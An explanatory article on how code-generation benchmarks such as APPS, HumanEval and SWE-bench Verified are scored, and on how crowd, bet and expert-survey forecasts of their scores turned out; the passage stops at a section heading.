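# Forecasts of code-generation benchmark scores, from APPS to SWE-bench Verified

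## How coding benchmarks are scored and how a forecast of a score is judged

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems for measuring how well an AI system writes software. Each problem comes with tests, so a computer can run the system's answer and mark it right or wrong. The score is usually the percentage of problems solved. Since 2021, people have tried to predict these scores on public forecasting sites, in surveys or expert panels, and by fitting a curve to past results.

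Benchmark scores are convenient to forecast because each is a number available on a known date. But the score depends on details that headlines leave out, such as how many tries the system had and what software was built around it. A forecaster who overlooks these details can get the score wrong even after predicting AI progress correctly.

Function-level benchmarks, such as APPS and HumanEval, require a model to write a short, self-contained program, while repository-level benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, require it to change an existing software project.

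### Short programs: APPS and HumanEval

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, including Codeforces and Kattis. They split the problems evenly between training and testing, and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. Most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve the introductory problems. Interview problems resemble those in technical job interviews, and competition problems are at the level of the hardest high-school and university contests.

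One problem in the set gives a string of digits and asks how many of its substrings (unbroken runs of digits) are even numbers. For the string 1234 the answer is 6 (2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234). The model receives the problem as plain text and must write a complete Python program that reads the input and prints the answer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had trained further on code, wrote a program that loops over every start and end point, turns each substring into a number and adds one to a counter if the number is even. The grading software ran the program on 18 prepared inputs and compared each printed answer with the correct one. All 18 matched, so the problem counted as solved.

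Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which a program passes every test, so a program that fails even one test counts as a failure. Top-1 strict accuracy allows the model to submit only one program per problem. Because strict scores were so low in 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the average share of tests passed, which is a more lenient measure. GPT-Neo, the best model they tried, passed about 15% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of those problems.

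A forecast of an APPS score means little unless it specifies the difficulty level, which matters as much as the measure. GPT-Neo scored 0.57% on interview problems and zero on competition problems. Its overall average was only 1.12% because the test set has 3,000 interview problems and 1,000 each of introductory and competition problems.

Passing every test does not prove that a program is correct. APPS problems have 21 tests on average, but some have only two, and an incorrect program can pass two yes-or-no tests by chance. The researchers checked by hand the problems with two or three tests that GPT-Neo had passed, and found that 9 of 18 passes were false. They judged the noise negligible, at under 1% of the problems of this kind. That judgment is fair for a model that solves half the benchmark, but GPT-Neo solved roughly 56 of 5,000 problems, so false passes may have made up a sixth of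 its total.

HumanEval is smaller and easier to run. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 problems by hand because their models had trained on public GitHub code, which already contained solutions to many contest problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name and a short description of what the function should do. The model then writes the body, which has to pass 7.7 tests on average. Codex, the OpenAI model introduced in the paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

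### Several attempts: pass@k

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of programs, n, counted the correct ones, c, and computed

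pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k programs that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of this quantity over all the problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 2 of them work. Then pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of those choices contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

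Chen and colleagues show that a simpler calculation from the 20% success rate, 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%, is too low on average. It in effect draws programs from the pool and puts them back, so the same failure can appear twice in one batch. The formula above uses only batches of different programs, each of which is a fair sample of k independent attempts.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 also depends on how a model's correct programs are spread across problems. If 2 out of 10 programs are correct on every problem, the scores are 20% and 78%. If the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, both scores are 20%. So there is no general way to convert one score into the other. Real models fall between these two cases, and the gap can still be very large. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), eight attempts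 doubled a model's score.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, APPS introductory | 3.9% | 5.5% (5 attempts) | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Codex, APPS introductory | 4.1% | 9.7% (5 attempts) | Chen and colleagues |
| Codex, HumanEval | 28.8% | 46.8% (10 attempts) | Chen and colleagues |
| EngGPT2, HumanEval | 45.2% | 92.0% (8 attempts) | *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* |

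A model graded on one submission per problem may still have generated many programs to choose from. APPS problem statements include a few worked examples of input and output. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and submitted one of the rest, without using the hidden tests to choose it. This raised the score on introductory problems from 4.1% to 22.8%.

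### Bug fixes in real projects: SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built their benchmark from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and programmers answer with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

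A typical SWE-bench task involves far more code than an APPS problem. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the human fix changes about 33 lines.

One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue reports that Sphinx formats a section called "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain setting is switched on. A model called SWE-Llama received the issue along with the files that the human programmer had edited, 1,558 lines of text in all, and returned a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. Grading then goes as follows:

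1. The software restores the project to its state just before the human fix and installs it.
2. It adds the tests from the human pull request, which the model has never seen.
3. It applies the model's patch, with one attempt at automatic repair if the patch is badly formatted.
4. It runs the tests and reads off which ones passed.

The task counts as resolved only if every test in two groups passes. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, and are included to check that the patch doesn't break something else. SWE-Llama found the right function, but its patch made Sphinx behave as if the setting were always on. A test that runs with the setting off therefore failed, and the model got no credit. The benchmark's headline score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks resolved.

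The best model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. No model could read a whole project at the time, so the researchers used a keyword search to choose which files to show. When they gave Claude 2 the files that the human had edited, its score rose to 4.8%. Developers later built scaffolds, software that lets a model search a project, run code and try again, and the differences in score became much larger. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold. This kind of effort, which researchers call elicitation, can raise a score tenfold with no change to the model, so a forecaster has to predict it too.

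OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because some of the original SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, the tests required a warning message with exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each. It removed a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and chose the final 500 from the rest. One task that passed the screening is a bug in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, in which a function crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The test checks that the function now returns the right expression.

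GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise may come from a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. A forecast of SWE-bench scores therefore helps little in predicting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that some faulty tests remained after the screening and found signs that models had seen solutions in training.

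Scores on the Verified set are not all comparable either. The official SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple programs that run a model in a loop with elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them. Epoch AI runs its own scaffold on 484 of the 500 tasks for its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Stating and judging a forecast

A full forecast gives a range as well as a best guess. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The 50% interval runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the forecaster gives even odds that the outcome will fall inside it. In some questions the score is fixed, say at 80%, and the forecaster predicts the date when a model will first reach it. The median is then a date, and the error is measured in months.

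Published ranges for groups can mean different things. A site may combine its users' probabilities into one distribution, whose 50% interval has the meaning above. A survey may instead report the middle half of its respondents' best guesses. That range measures disagreement, so it can be narrow even if every respondent is very unsure.

Each question also needs rules for its resolution, the official outcome that settles it. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked for the best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. They accepted only pass@1, because an engineer fixing a bug does not usually have the hidden tests to choose between attempts. This excluded a 71.7% result for OpenAI's o3 model, which they classed as the best of five attempts. The rule is sensible, but another question-writer could have chosen a different one, and the same forecast would then have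 been judged against a different outcome.

The simplest way to judge a forecast is its signed error, the outcome minus the median. A positive error means AI systems did better than the forecaster expected. The other basic check is whether the interval contained the outcome, and a forecast can do well on one check and badly on the other. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 65%. Ana forecast a median of 60%, with a 50% interval from 58% to 62%, so her error is only 5 points but the outcome falls outside her interval. Ben forecast 45%, with an interval from 25% to 66%, which contains the outcome even though his error is 20 points.

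Ana's forecast missed by 5 points and Ben's by 20. But Ana was overconfident, because the result fell outside her interval. If her uncertainty was roughly bell-shaped, she had given a score of 65% or more only about a 5% chance. Ben's central guess was poor, but his range included the result. Ana's forecast would have been more useful to someone who needed a single number, and Ben's to someone preparing for surprises.

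A single miss does not show that Ana is overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals should miss half the time, so the fair test is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals over many questions. This test is weak when there are few questions. Over six independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals will contain one outcome or none about 11% of the time. Questions that resolve on the same model's score are not independent, so several misses on them may be little more evidence of overconfidence than one. Coverage also doesn't measure how useful the intervals are. A range from 0% to 100% never misses, so a record should give the width of the intervals as well as their coverage.

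### Why scores trace an S

Scores on a benchmark often stay near zero for a while, climb quickly, and then level off near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a short formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the score is 50%. The number α sets how steeply the score rises with capability, and it reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A weak model fails nearly every task, so a small improvement barely changes its score. Once its capability reaches the range where most of the tasks lie, each improvement lets it solve many more of them. Near the top, only a few hard tasks remain, so the score rises slowly again. If capability grows steadily over time, the score follows an S-shaped curve.

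Earlier work supports this shape. Chen and colleagues found that HumanEval scores follow such a curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) modelled scores against release dates in the same way.

On this curve, a percentage point represents a larger gain in capability near 90% than near 50%. The curve's inverse is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Steady growth in capability is a straight line on the logit scale. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, and going from 90% to 91% adds 0.12. If the logit rises by 1 each year, gaining one percentage point takes about two weeks near 50% and about six weeks near 90%. A forecast of 90% for an outcome of 95% is therefore further off on the logit scale than a forecast of 50% for an outcome of 60%.

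The logit scale assumes that a perfect solver would score 100%, but Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below that. If the true ceiling were 95%, a model at 90% would be much nearer the top than its ordinary logit indicates. Reducing a model's capability to a single number is also a simplification. On SWE-bench Verified, some Claude models did better than the formula predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

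The flat start of the curve makes scores on a new benchmark hard to forecast. When nearly every score is close to zero, the data give little indication of when scores will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason.

HumanEval scores have risen almost to the maximum. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in July 2021. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, at 47.0% and a version of Meta's Code Llama at 69.5%. By December 2025, *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) had measured 96.95% for the larger of two Qwen3-Coder models. These results come from different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. The rise from 28.8% to 69.5% was 41 points, or 1.7 on the logit scale. The rise from there to 96.95% was smaller in points (27)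 but larger on the logit scale (2.6), so whether progress seems to have slowed or sped up depends on the scale used.

By then the benchmark was saturated, meaning that scores were so near the top that it could no longer distinguish between good models. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model scored 96.34%, which differs from the other model's score by one problem out of 164.

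## Crowd forecasts and a public bet on APPS, 2021 to 2025

Metaculus is a public website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. In June 2021, soon after APPS came out, the site opened a question on when an AI would solve 80% of the benchmark's hardest problems. In April 2022, two researchers offered a public bet on AI progress that had an APPS score among its conditions. That August, Metaculus added a group of questions on how high scores on the easiest APPS problems would be each year. HumanEval also became very popular, but nobody seems to have registered a forecast of its scores in this way.

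### The best score on introductory problems

On 20 August 2022, Metaculus (2022) opened a group of four questions on the best top-1 accuracy for introductory APPS problems, one for each year from 2022 to 2025.

The group had only nine forecasters in late 2024, and 43 by the time it closed in September 2025. Results are available for two of the years, but only six people forecast one and seven forecast the other.

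| Year | Forecasters | Median | 50% interval | Result | Result minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 11.9% | 6.5% to 19.5% | 7.08% | −4.8 points |
| 2023 | 7 | 42.5% | 32.9% to 54.6% | 54.5% | +12.0 points |

Metaculus displays these results without their years, but the scores make the years fairly certain. The first equals the single-attempt score in *CodeRL* (July 2022), and the second equals the score in *CodeChain* (October 2023).

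Both results fell just inside their 50% intervals. The 2022 result was 0.6 percentage points above the bottom of its interval, and the 2023 result was 0.1 points below the top. The crowd was too optimistic about 2022 and too pessimistic about 2023. The second error was much larger in percentage points, but the two were about the same size on the logit scale (−0.57 and +0.48).

The community's forecasts earned a baseline score of 55.1 for 2022 but −1.0 for 2023, according to Metaculus. A flat forecast, which treats every permitted outcome as equally likely, scores zero, so the community's forecasts for 2023 were on average no better than a flat guess. The site averages this score over the life of a question, so early forecasts count as well as the final one in the table.

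#### Why the 2022 result was so low

The score that settled the 2022 question was already about six weeks old when the question opened, so a forecast that repeated it would have been exactly right. The forecasters expected a further gain by the end of the year, but there was none by the official count.

*CodeRL* used a fairly small model, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The researchers first trained it on correct solutions to the APPS training problems. The model then wrote its own programs and received a reward for each: −1 if the program did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. A second network learned to predict these outcomes, which helped identify the parts of a program that led to the result. The trained model scored nearly twice as high as GPT-Neo, which was more than three times as large.

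But a much higher score was also public before the question opened. *CodeT* (2022), published later in July, tested the newer Codex model code-davinci-002 on all 5,000 test problems. With one attempt per problem and no special training on APPS, the model solved 27.2% of the introductory problems.

CodeT then raised this to 34.6% by choosing among 50 attempts without using the hidden tests. The model writes test cases as well as programs, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups programs that pass the same tests, multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and submits a program from the group with the highest product.

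An example from HumanEval shows why CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass. The task is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. One group of 61 correct programs passed 218 of the model's tests. Another group of 30 passed 226, but wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. Counting tests alone would have favoured the second group, but the products were 13,298 and 6,780, so CodeT chose a program from the first.

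The method raised code-davinci-002's score on the full HumanEval benchmark from 47.0% to 65.8%. A forecaster in mid-2022 would have had to anticipate this gain of about 19 points without a new model.

Both of the APPS scores in *CodeT* seem to fit the wording of the 2022 question. They didn't settle it, possibly because *CodeRL* presented its own score as a new record, in a table that included the original Codex but not code-davinci-002. The choice of score changes how accurate the 2022 forecast looks and, to a lesser extent, the 2023 forecast too.

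| Year | Score that might have counted | Result | Result minus median | Inside the 50% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CodeRL (official) | 7.1% | −4.8 | Yes |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002, one attempt | 27.2% | +15.3 | No |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002 with CodeT | 34.6% | +22.7 | No |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, one attempt | 48.0% | +5.5 | Yes |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 with CodeChain (official) | 54.5% | +12.0 | Yes |
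| 2023 | The same, with finished programs filtered | 62.7% | +20.2 | No |

The crowd overestimated progress in 2022 by the official count, but it would have badly underestimated progress if either code-davinci-002 score had counted. The 2022 question is poor evidence of a bias in either direction because it had six forecasters and a disputable outcome.

#### Model and method in 2023

The 2023 record came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with extra software around it. In *CodeChain*, GPT-3.5 writes 20 programs for each problem, dividing each program into small functions. The software discards programs that fail example tests, groups similar functions from the rest, and picks a typical function from each group. GPT-3.5 then writes 20 new programs with these functions as suggestions. The process can run for up to five rounds.

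The process added 6.5 points to GPT-3.5's score of 48.0%, so most of the improvement since 2022 came from the model. The process helped more on harder problems, more than doubling the competition-level score from 5.4% to 12.4%.

The site apparently did not count scores in either year if they came from filtering finished programs with example tests. If it had, the original Codex's 22.8% from 2021 would have beaten CodeRL. But the site did count CodeChain's score, though CodeChain uses the same kind of filtering between rounds. The difference between one attempt and many is slight here, and a forecaster in 2022 could hardly have known where the site would draw the line.

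The low official result for 2022 also makes progress look faster than it was. The official score rose from 7.08% to 54.5% in a year, a gain of 47 points, or 2.75 on the logit scale. Measured from CodeT's 34.6%, the gain is 20 points, or 0.82 in logits. A forecaster who extended the official trend on the logit scale would have started with a rate of progress more than three times too high.

#### The unsettled years

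In June 2026 the group as a whole was still unresolved, almost six months after its scheduled date of 31 December 2025. In March 2025, Metaculus displayed 91.6 next to the group's title, probably the crowd's median forecast for one of the remaining years.

The leading candidate for the best APPS score of 2024 is 87.2%, from a method called LPW. It ranks first on the *Code Generation on APPS* leaderboard at Papers With Code 2, a site that preserves results from an older archive. LPW uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan a solution, write the program, and revise it over several rounds.

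*Planning-Driven Programming* (2024), the paper that introduced LPW, used only 139 APPS problems across all three levels. The published percentages fit 46 or 47 problems per level, so a score of 87.2% would mean 41 of 47 problems solved. Sampling error alone would then be about 10 points in either direction. If the site accepts this score, the result will be nearly as uncertain as some of the forecasts.

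Using the leaderboard as the authority would also cause problems. Papers With Code 2 lists CodeRL at 20%, not 7.08%, and code-davinci-002 at 31.92%. It omits CodeChain's 54.5% and includes only a weaker model from the same paper, at 26.29%. It also dates MoTCoder-32B-V1.5's score of 68.44% to December 2023. That is apparently the date of the paper, and the version number suggests that the model came later. If that date were accepted, the 2023 result would be 14 points above the crowd's interval.

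### Eighty percent of the competition problems

Metaculus' question on competition-level problems (2021) is the older one and has a much higher threshold. Forecasters predict the date when an AI will first exceed 80% top-1 strict accuracy on these problems. When the question opened on 18 June 2021, the best model in the APPS paper could not solve any of them. The question can stay open until June 2081.

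The forecast changed little across four snapshots from 2025. These snapshots are too late to show how the crowd reacted to GPT-4 in 2023.

| Snapshot in 2025 | Median | 50% interval | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2027 | 2025 to 2029 | 139 |
| Early July | 8 April 2027 | 31 July 2025 to 7 November 2029 | 139 |
| July | 5 April 2027 | 21 July 2025 to 12 November 2029 | 140 |
| October | 26 May 2027 | 27 September 2025 to 21 February 2030 | 141 |

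The March and early July figures come from Metaculus. The October forecast appeared in a list beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), a yes-or-no question on the same site that drew 489 forecasters. The crowd gave that event a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

Between July and October, the median for the 80% question moved back by 51 days. A median can reasonably stay the same as time passes if forecasters learn nothing new. But three other explanations are worth testing: the forecasts were out of date, the rules were very strict, or nobody was publishing the scores needed to resolve the question.

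#### Were the forecasts out of date?

The question gained only two forecasters between March and October. That count doesn't measure how often existing forecasters revised their numbers, but the intervals provide some evidence of it.

In the October snapshot, the crowd gave a 25% chance to dates before 27 September 2025, although no result had settled the question by then. If the event had not happened, removing that 25% leaves 75%, half of which is 37.5%. The updated median is therefore the date at which the original forecast reaches 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. That date lies between May 2027 and February 2030, probably in 2028. Forecasters who had only accounted for the passage of time would have given a median about a year later than the crowd's.

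More charitably, some forecasters may have thought that a model could already pass and that somebody would publish the score later, which would make it reasonable to leave some probability on past dates. The snapshots don't show whether that probability reflects this belief or neglect.

#### How strict is the rule?

Having to succeed on the first try makes a big difference in contest programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports results from two 2024 Codeforces contests. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, made 1,162 attempts at each of 18 problems. Averaged over the problems, about 43% of its attempts were correct. When the researchers ranked the attempts and allowed up to ten submissions per problem, the model solved 14 of the 18, or 78%.

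The results also varied in ways that the official difficulty ratings do not explain. Only 9 of the 1,162 attempts at one problem rated 1700 worked, compared with 918 at a much harder problem rated 2500. A model that can solve most of a problem set can therefore still fall well short of 80% on first attempts.

These problems are not from APPS, so the percentages don't apply to it, but they show that the strict rule could have delayed a positive result for models of that generation.

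#### Who still reports APPS scores?

Most published scores on competition problems come from academic papers, and the most recent scores are for models that were no longer new. The table gives single-submission scores, some for a model alone and some for a model with extra software.

| Published | System | Introductory | Competition | Problems tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-Neo | 3.9% | 0.0% | 5,000 | *CodeRL* |
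| July 2022 | CodeRL | 7.1% | 0.8% | 5,000 | *CodeRL* |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 5,000 | *CodeT* |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 with CodeT | 34.6% | 2.2% | 5,000 | *CodeT* |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 48.0% | 5.4% | 5,000 | *CodeChain* |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 with CodeChain | 54.5% | 12.4% | 5,000 | *CodeChain* |
| November 2024 | GPT-4o with LPW | 87.2% | 34.8% | 139 | Papers With Code 2 |

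LPW's competition score comes from *SEMAG* (March 2026), a later paper that compared several methods using GPT-4o. The model solved 13% of the competition problems without extra software, 28.3% with a method called LDB, 32.6% with SEMAG itself, and 34.8% with LPW. These percentages again fit a set of 46 problems, so LPW's lead over SEMAG would be a single problem (16 against 15). SEMAG did better on the easier levels.

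Researchers were still testing GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, on APPS almost two years later. Wizwand, an automated tracker of benchmark results, listed a slightly higher best score of 38% on competition problems in June 2026. Newer models program far better than GPT-4o, so even that figure is weak evidence of what the strongest systems could score.

In early 2025, Ånestrand (2025) noted in *Forecasting AGI* that nobody had tested most of the best models on APPS and that the current record was unclear. GPT-4 had scored about 22% on both APPS and SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's o3 had reportedly reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so he concluded that o3 would probably get more than 50% on APPS. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on GPT-4's scores on the two benchmarks, and a scaffold can change either score substantially.

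A model's APPS score can differ a lot between evaluations, as GPT-4's results show. Inspect Evals is a collection of evaluation software hosted by the UK government. Its *APPS* page reports that GPT-4 scored 58% on introductory problems, 30% on interview problems and 16% on competition problems, with 50 problems at each level. The page also quotes another paper's scores of 35%, 14% and 15%. A third group got 54% on interview problems from the same version of GPT-4 that scored 30% in Inspect Evals, probably because that group had built more software around the model.

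Small samples make this worse. *CodeChain* reports that GPT-4 scored 71% on introductory problems, but the test included only 14 of them and three competition problems. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists these percentages in the same table as scores on the full test set. A forecaster using that table could easily mistake a result on 20 problems for a result on all 5,000.

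Even someone who tested a new model could get a misleading result, because Inspect Evals by default limits a run to 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per problem. A reasoning model can use that many before it starts to write a program.

The missing scores seem the most important of the three explanations. A strict rule makes success harder, but models keep improving. If nobody publishes an APPS result, the question stays open however good the models become. A forecast of the date therefore has to estimate both when a model will be able to pass and when somebody will run the test and report the result. The question was still open in October 2025.

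The same gap affects a far more prominent forecast. *Forecasting AGI* describes a Metaculus question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive. One of its four requirements is 90% accuracy on APPS with a single attempt per problem. The others are a difficult conversation test, a high score on academic questions and the ability to assemble a model car. In February 2025 the community's median forecast was mid-2030. Even if a system met the other three requirements, somebody would still have to test it on APPS, a benchmark from 2021.

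### The Barnett and Besiroglu bet

In the spring of 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put more than 30% probability on AI being only three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven events:

- a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge
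- a training run for a single model using more than 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator
- top-1 strict accuracy above 80% on the competition problems in APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that can unload a dishwasher reliably and at roughly human speed
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

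Barnett and Besiroglu would win if at most one of these happened before the deadline. Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

Barnett and Besiroglu stood to win $1,500 or lose $500 on the 2030 bet, so they would break even on average with a 25% chance of winning. Barnett expected to lose that bet but took it because he thought his chances were better than 25%. For the 2026 bet, the break-even chance was 50%.

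Helm-Burger, on the other side of the bet, needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two events would happen by 2030. Several readers objected that the bet didn't contradict the original post, which had given only about a 30% chance to something more extreme. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their conditions fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took the 30% seriously should give those conditions a much higher chance. Others pointed out that people who expect a catastrophe have little use for money afterwards. The small number of takers is therefore weak evidence of what people believed.

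Opinions differed about APPS in particular. The bet was prompted by a post whose author had since retracted it and thought only the MMLU and APPS conditions were likely to be met in the scenario it described. Barnett and Besiroglu treated APPS as one of several signs that AI was approaching general ability.

Their rules for APPS required the score to appear in a public document and excluded any result where test problems had been in the training data. The score could come from one model or several working together.

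#### Two concessions

Barnett's confidence fell within months. After a large improvement on MATH, he downloaded the dataset and found that many of its problems were routine exercises. He then put his chances of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which were the break-even points. By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose, and on 16 March 2023 he conceded.

When Barnett conceded, he did not think he had lost yet. GPT-4 had just come out with an average of 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it exceeded 80% on each of the 57 tasks. He conceded because he thought a loss was very likely and preferred to settle at once. Besiroglu conceded separately on 23 December 2023. The note recording his concession gives no reasons.

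In a retrospective, Barnett called the bet a bad one even for somebody who expected slow progress. He found that he had misjudged nearly all seven conditions. Existing trends would have met the conditions on MMLU and computing power if they had continued, and he had overestimated the difficulty of MATH. He still considered only the dishwashing robot a sound choice. He was surprised that so few people had taken the other side.

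He criticized APPS because its tests accepted incorrect programs, as DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, a system for contest programming, had shown. He had missed this when he wrote the bet. The concern was justified, because false passes make a threshold easier to reach.

Even with weak tests, the measured scores stayed far below the 80% that the bet required. When Barnett conceded, the best result for code-davinci-002 on competition problems was 7.0%, even with its programs filtered by example tests. By the time Besiroglu conceded, *CodeChain* had reached 15.1% with similar filtering. GPT-4o with LPW later scored 34.8% on a small sample.

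APPS had little effect on the outcome of the bet, because Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if any two of the seven events happened, and progress on others was faster. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) resolved at 94.8%, above the bet's 90% threshold, although the bet also banned calculators. If this score met the bet's terms, one more event would have been enough for them to lose.

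This makes the bet limited evidence about forecasting code generation. Two well-informed people came to regard their overall view of AI progress as too conservative, but no published APPS score had met their condition when they conceded, so the concessions do not show that they were wrong about APPS.

Even a modern model that scored 80% could still have failed the bet's rule about training data. The APPS problems come from public websites, and a model trained on large amounts of web text may well have seen them. *Planning-Driven Programming* dealt with this risk in another of its tests by using problems published after GPT-4o's training data ended, which is not possible with APPS because it is a fixed set from 2021.

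## Expert panels on short programs and contest problems

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but two organisations have put similar questions to people picked for their expertise. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine-learning researchers when an AI system would be able to write a simple program. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller panel how well the best model would score on very hard contest problems.

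### When could an AI write quicksort?

AI Impacts researchers helped run a survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. One item asked when an AI could write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". Quicksort is a standard way to sort a list by repeatedly splitting it into smaller and larger items. The system would have to write the code rather than just sort lists, given only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work.

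The respondents predicted when this would be feasible, rather than when somebody would do it. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added people who had published in four more venues. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so the Python date for 2023 comes from around 250 of the 2,778 respondents.

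Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* takes its date for the Python item from the median answers, while 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* takes its date from a chart of combined forecasts.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Date with an even chance | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2026 (median answer) | Alexander |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2025 (median answer) | Alexander |
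| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2027 (combined forecast) | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2025 (combined forecast) | 80,000 Hours |

The two dates for 2022 probably differ because of how the answers were combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Suppose three people think a task has an even chance of being achieved within two, three and twenty years respectively. The median answer is three years, but at that point the first person might give a 70% chance, the second 50% and the third almost nothing, which averages to about 40%. The combined forecast would then reach 50% some time after three years.

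On the combined measure, the date moved about two years earlier between the surveys. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who had named a number of years for each probability. After trimming extreme answers, they found that these respondents' estimates fell by about 2.5 years on average, but the uncertainty ranged from a rise of 0.65 years to a fall of 5.7 (p = 0.077). If the estimates are waiting times counted from each survey, as the paper's wording suggests, the time between the surveys accounts for more than a year of the fall. So the evidence that researchers changed their minds about this task is fairly weak, even though they moved most of the other dates earlier too.

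The forecasts were also wide. In 2016 the median answers were a 10% chance by 2019 and 90% by 2036. In 2023 the middle half of the combined forecast ran from roughly 2023 to 2028. This range reflects both disagreement between the researchers and each researcher's uncertainty.

### What models could already do

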